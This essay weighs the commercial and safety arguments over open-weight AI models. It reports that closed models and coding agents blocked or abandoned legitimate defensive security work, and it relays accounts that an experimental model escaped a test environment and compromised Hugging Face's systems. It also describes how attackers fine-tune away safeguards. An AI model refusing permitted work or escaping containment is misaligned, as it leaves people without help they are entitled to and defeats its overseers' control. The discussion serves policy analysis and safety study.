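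Prices explain how both can be true. If open models handle a share s of all tokens, at an average price p₁, and closed models handle the rest at p₂, then

open share of spending = s·p₁ / (s·p₁ + (1 − s)·p₂)

Menlo's average prices are $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, open models would receive 4.2% of spending if they handled 19% of tokens. They would have to handle 84% of tokens to receive half of spending.

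Spending on open models rose even as their share of total spending fell, because businesses increased their spending on closed models faster. Cailian Press (2026), a Chinese financial news service, reports from the same study that open-model use grew 22.5-fold in a year while the average price fell from $0.45 to $0.13. Together, these figures imply that spending on open models was about six and a half times what it was the year before.

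Other measures of use differ widely, mainly because they cover different customers. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models. Nagle and Yue found closed models far ahead there in 2025, but Tunguz now finds the reverse. Databricks, which sells data and AI software to large companies, saw the open share quadruple in four months (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*).

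| Customers and source | Date | Open share of tokens or use | Open share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter (Nagle and Yue) | 2025 | about 20% | about 4% |
| OpenRouter (Tunguz) | 2026 | 69.1% | not given |
| US businesses (Menlo) | September 2025 | 11% | 6% |
| US businesses (Menlo) | September 2026 | 19% | 4% |
| Databricks customers (Blake) | July 2026 | 7.3% | not given |
| Databricks customers (Blake) | November 2026 | 30.9% | not given |

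Even with 69.1% of tokens, open models would account for only about 29% of spending at Menlo's average prices. Spending figures leave out some of open models' value, because companies that run a model themselves pay nothing per token.

Low revenue for open models is consistent with Asay's third column, because he expects the shared layer to earn little, as the Linux kernel does. But he also expects the money to move to the layers above the model, and much of it has gone to the companies with the best closed models. Menlo estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 69% of business AI spending in 2026, up from 50% the year before. Applications of every kind came to $77.3 billion, less than half the total. Asay could reply that these labs sell more than weights. Okoone argues that companies pay a premium for support, legal protection and someone to hold responsible. These belong to the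 upper layers, and the spending figures don't separate them from the model.

Customers do resist the highest prices. Nolan, citing the payments company Ramp, reports that Claude Fable 5, then probably the most advanced model on sale, made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. But most of the other 94% went to Anthropic's cheaper closed models, so customers who want a model that is "good enough" need not choose an open one. The greater risk to the closed labs may be losing their largest customers, who have the most to save by switching. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's economist Kharazian (2026), finds that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue.

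### Who pays for the next open model

Asay's mechanism depends on companies that earn their money elsewhere and will pay for the shared layer. Meta once looked like the best example, since it sells advertising and could gain from making rivals' models worth less. In March 2026, Interconnects doubted that this reasoning holds once taking part costs billions of dollars. Meta's releases had already slowed. It never released the weights of Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, and it described the closed Muse Spark as "not suitable for open sourcing". In August it promised the weights of the smaller Muse Glimmer, then announced a newer version before delivering them. According to RedMonk, neither version's weights were out in early September.

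Amazon, by contrast, has moved towards open models. In 2025 Matt Garman, who runs its cloud business, said of them, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." A year later Amazon released Ergo. The release fits Asay's account of selfish openness, because Amazon sells computing and Ergo's licence makes large rival hosts negotiate before they can offer the model. NVIDIA has a similar reason to fund its Nemotron models, which help it sell chips. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma warn in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026) that technology giants can use openness to entrench their own power.

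The Chinese companies behind most of the leading open models have less to fall back on. DeepSeek took in about $71 million in the first seven months of 2026 and lost about $106 million, according to figures Nolan relays, and it was seeking another $7.4 billion from investors. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Because Moonshot had published the weights, others could serve the customers it could not. Menlo attributes 61% of US businesses' open-model spending to Kimi, but an American host can run the model and keep much of that money. By August Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they would earn from K3, a kind of claim that Linux's developers never had on the companies that host Linux.

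The Chinese state also supports Chinese labs through an $8 billion investment fund. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, cautions in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that outsiders can't tell how much the labs depend on subsidies. Artzi adds that if Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models, as American companies allege, then closed labs are paying part of the cost of developing open models.

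If one large contributor left Linux, the others could keep developing the same code. If Moonshot's investors stopped funding it, people could keep using and adapting Kimi K3, but anyone who wanted a successor would have to pay for a new training run, probably without Moonshot's data.

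## Does Asay's case answer the safety argument for closed models?

Asay's case doesn't answer the safety argument, because he barely addresses it. His columns on open models between 2022 and 2025 argue from usefulness and competition. None of them seems to discuss whether a powerful open model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Other supporters of open models have replied to that worry, and some of their replies are good.

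Asay comes closest to answering the safety argument in two places. In *How much will openness matter to AI?* he lists guardrails among the private layers that companies will sell on top of open models. Those guardrails protect the company's service, but they don't stop someone from downloading the same weights and running them without guardrails. In the DeepSeek column, as Slashdot quotes it, he predicts that the open-source movement will "frustrate all efforts to contain it". He means this as praise, but people who want the most capable weights kept closed are worried precisely because they agree that nobody can contain a released model.

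### The argument for keeping weights closed

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made an early version of the safety argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). The argument depends on what a developer can still do after release. A company that runs a closed model can check requests for signs of misuse, block some answers, close accounts, repair failed safeguards, or switch the model off. If it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this to the copies on other people's machines. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), warns that there is no way to roll back every copy.

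Safeguards inside the model don't solve the problem. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with further training, which takes very little work compared with building the model. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several hundred training steps or fewer consistently undo existing protections.

Few proponents of the safety argument want to close every model. Tech Policy Press' *How to Regulate Unsecured Open-Source AI* opposes releasing the most capable models and favours rules based on a model's abilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a similar position in July 2026. According to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

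This narrower version of the argument can be reconciled with Asay's columns. If most businesses need only a model that is good enough, they lose little when a developer holds back its most dangerous one. A company that uses a model to sort support requests doesn't need one that can break into networks. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* rejects this compromise, partly because frontier models are becoming part of the whole economy. But that objection depends on businesses needing frontier models, which Asay mostly denies.

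### What closed access allowed Anthropic to do

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It let selected organisations use the model to find and fix faults in their own software before attackers had a similar one. *AI #162*, a newsletter issue posted on the forum LessWrong, praises this as "differential access". In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with added safeguards. Anthropic could not have done any of this if it had already published the weights.

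Safety was probably not the only reason for the delay. The same newsletter notes that Anthropic called Mythos very expensive to run and wanted to make it more efficient before a general release. The danger was also hard for outsiders to judge. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) notes that outsiders could not tell how many false alarms the model raised. It adds that such models work best on widely used software like the major browsers and the Linux kernel. Giving the makers of that software early access was therefore sensible, but it did less for small firms with old or unusual code.

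The advantage is also temporary, because open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months. That estimate comes from general tests, which are only a limited measure of hacking ability. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that cybersecurity ability doesn't rise smoothly with general performance and depends heavily on the software around the model. Still, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that the industry expects open-weight models with dangerous hacking ability within a year.

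Closed access therefore gives defenders some months. Their usefulness depends on how many faults defenders can repair, and Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* raises the question of which faults will never be fixed.

### Marginal risk, and how OpenAI tested for it

The best-known reply to the safety argument appears in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. The paper argues that critics of open models often fail to measure marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. A model that explains how a virus spreads adds almost no risk if a textbook or an older model explains it just as well.

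OpenAI applied this idea before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight model, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain that testing only the released version would not have been enough, because an attacker can change it. They simulated an attacker who had expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then tested it.

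The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on one test by a single point and lost on the rest. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In separate tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than a version of DeepSeek's R1 that could search the web. On most biology tests, some existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss.

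OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked about the release. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to the High level in OpenAI's safety framework, which in biology means giving novices real help in making known biological threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High, and the company published the weights.

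Wallace and colleagues gave the rival open models no such training, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This biased the comparison somewhat against gpt-oss, so the finding of little added risk is more convincing. But the result applies to a model from 2025. In cybersecurity, the researchers compared gpt-oss with closed models that were then well below expert level, and Mythos has since changed what counts as a dangerous model.

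Marginal risk also has a weakness as a rule for deciding what to release, because small increases can add up. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model that scores four points above the best open one at the time on a test of dangerous biology. Each could say that its release added little, but together they would have raised the top score by 40 points. OpenAI's first question guards against this by setting a limit that doesn't move when other companies release models.

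Many developers may not have asked whether their models are safe to release, either. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting tests comparable to OpenAI's. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found large differences in safety practice between developers and countries, and no shared standard for when to release an advanced model. It proposes tiers of openness, with fuller release for models that developers can show are safe.

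### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If attackers can train safeguards away, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological threats.

Their filter first flagged every document that contained two or more terms from a list of suspicious terms, which was about 8% of the text. In the strict version, the researchers discarded all the flagged documents. In a looser version, used for the last part of training, a small language model screened them and kept the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

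The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated tasks but knew much less about the dangerous subjects. They substantially resisted relearning those subjects when researchers trained them on the kind of text that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after training lasted less than a tenth as long.

OpenAI had less success with a milder measure. It roughly halved several of the biology datasets used for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect when they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model whose data had not been reduced in this way. The two studies used different models and tests, but a likely reason for their different results is that a model can learn a fact from half the documents that contain it.

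Even thorough filtering has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool, and every defence O'Brien and colleagues tried failed against an attack that combined supplying such information with further training. The models were small, with 6.9 billion weights against Ergo's 1.1 trillion. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, because a model that is good at finding and fixing faults in code needs much of the knowledge an attacker would want.

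Filtering would let a developer publish weights with less risk, so it is among the more promising ways to keep the benefits Asay describes. But only the original developer can do it, and only before release, so the tens of thousands of developers whom Asay admires for improving DeepSeek's models can't add it later.

### The risks of relying on closed models

Keeping weights closed also creates dangers, as the open-source platform Hugging Face found in July 2026. The Atlantic Council relays preliminary accounts that an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff asked leading American models for help, but the models blocked their requests. According to The Stack's *Open models, closed thinking*, the staff then used GLM-5.2, a less capable open-weight model from China, which handled the work easily.

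*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, an issue of DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, describes a similar result. A team asked two coding agents, one running Fable 5 and the other GPT-5.6 Sol, to review the security of the team's own project. One agent stopped early and the other tried to switch to a weaker model, because the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

A closed lab could fix part of this by vetting defenders in advance, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But a small organisation under attack may not have been vetted, and it needs nobody's approval to run an open-weight model on its own servers. The incident also shows that closed weights protect only against misuse by outsiders, since they did not stop OpenAI from losing control of its own model.

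Open weights also let outside researchers study a model directly, without relying on the developer's own account of it. Interconnects argues that strong open models just below the danger level make that danger easier to assess, since otherwise everyone must depend on a single private company to judge how secure their software is. It does not consider Mythos a good enough reason to halt progress in open models.

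The control that allows a dangerous closed model to be withdrawn also allows a useful one to be withdrawn from an ally. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Northwoods Security Notes' *The Vendor Who Disappears* compares this to a government seizing a supplier. Fable 5 was public again by 1 July, according to O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch* (2026), and selected organisations could use Mythos. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Nolan (2026), in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, that the cutoff had "woken everyone up". Gomez sells an alternative to American suppliers, but other countries' worry is reasonable.

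*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warned that rules made in the name of safety could concentrate power, and preferred regulating high-risk applications over regulating models. This would work for a bank or a hospital, which a regulator can inspect, but it would not constrain a criminal with a copy of the weights, and the safety argument is mainly about such criminals.

### Can governments or companies contain open models?

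Soon after the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist, Asay claimed that no single country, company or government can contain open source. The blacklist is weak evidence for his claim because it restricts what American companies may supply to the academy but doesn't stop the academy from publishing a model or anyone else from downloading one.

Asay is right about models already released, and the safety argument starts from the same fact. But his case doesn't extend to future models, because training a leading model takes so much money and computing power that only a few companies publish one, and each can stop. Meta did this when it kept Behemoth and Muse Spark closed. AI Frontiers reports that Meta cited "novel safety concerns" for withholding its most capable models, though it also had commercial reasons.

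Governments can act at the same point. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. Other open-source exports would need a licence, which exporters could get through a simplified procedure. Beijing thus accepts that it can't recall what has already been released, but officials would have a say over future releases. The commerce ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable, so the controls may change little in practice. But most of the leading open-weight models come from China, and a stricter policy there would slow the movement that Asay says nobody can contain.

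In July 2026, as dri.es recounts, Axios reported that American officials had considered restricting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. More than 230 organisations signed a letter defending open weights. The signatories included Meta and Microsoft, and the head of NVIDIA, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter in his first post on X, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "having more models is a good thing", while another OpenAI executive mused that the government could get every agency to issue guidance that would spread fear and doubt about the Chinese models. By September, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", in Mozilla's words.

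A ban would have been hard to define. The Atlantic Council asks how it would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. But a ban would not need to reach every copy to have an effect. Large companies obey the law and have auditors, so most would stop using the models. In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees proposed a narrower ban on using Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The Record covered their report in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*.

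Such rules would therefore constrain the enterprises Asay writes for and barely affect attackers. They may make sense as a way to avoid dependence on China, but testing models before release, which Amodei supports, would do more to protect against misuse.

### Did DeepSeek stop being Chinese?

Asay also wrote that DeepSeek "stopped being Chinese the minute it was released on Hugging Face". If he means where data goes, he is right for companies that run the weights themselves. Some early American restrictions were broader. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* reports that NASA and the US Navy told their staff not to use DeepSeek at all.

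However, a model's biases and security weaknesses remain when someone else runs its weights. One Slashdot reader objected that the model would stop being Chinese only if someone produced a version without its leaning towards the Communist Party. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that several DeepSeek models it tested repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which has an interest in promoting American AI, but these are serious faults for a company that wants to let an agent handle its email.

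Other readers replied that clear instructions remove much of the political bias, and that anyone can train the rest away. They may well be right, but the same freedom to change the weights also lets people train away a model's refusal to help with a weapon. So when Asay argues that a released model belongs to whoever adapts it, he implicitly concedes the safety advocates' main point.

A company that has downloaded a model's weights can still depend on the original developer. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's free models to Huawei's strategy in telecoms: give the weights away, sell the products around them, and profit from customers who can't easily leave. Interconnected's *Chinese Open Source* describes how Beijing was once ambivalent about open source but made it part of its strategy for innovation and soft power. The House chairmen warned that removing Chinese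 models from American companies later would take years. They probably overstate the difficulty for a company that only rents a model, though less so for one that has fine-tuned it. A company that wants to stay with Kimi will need the next version from Moonshot, and under Beijing's draft Moonshot might need an export licence to publish it.
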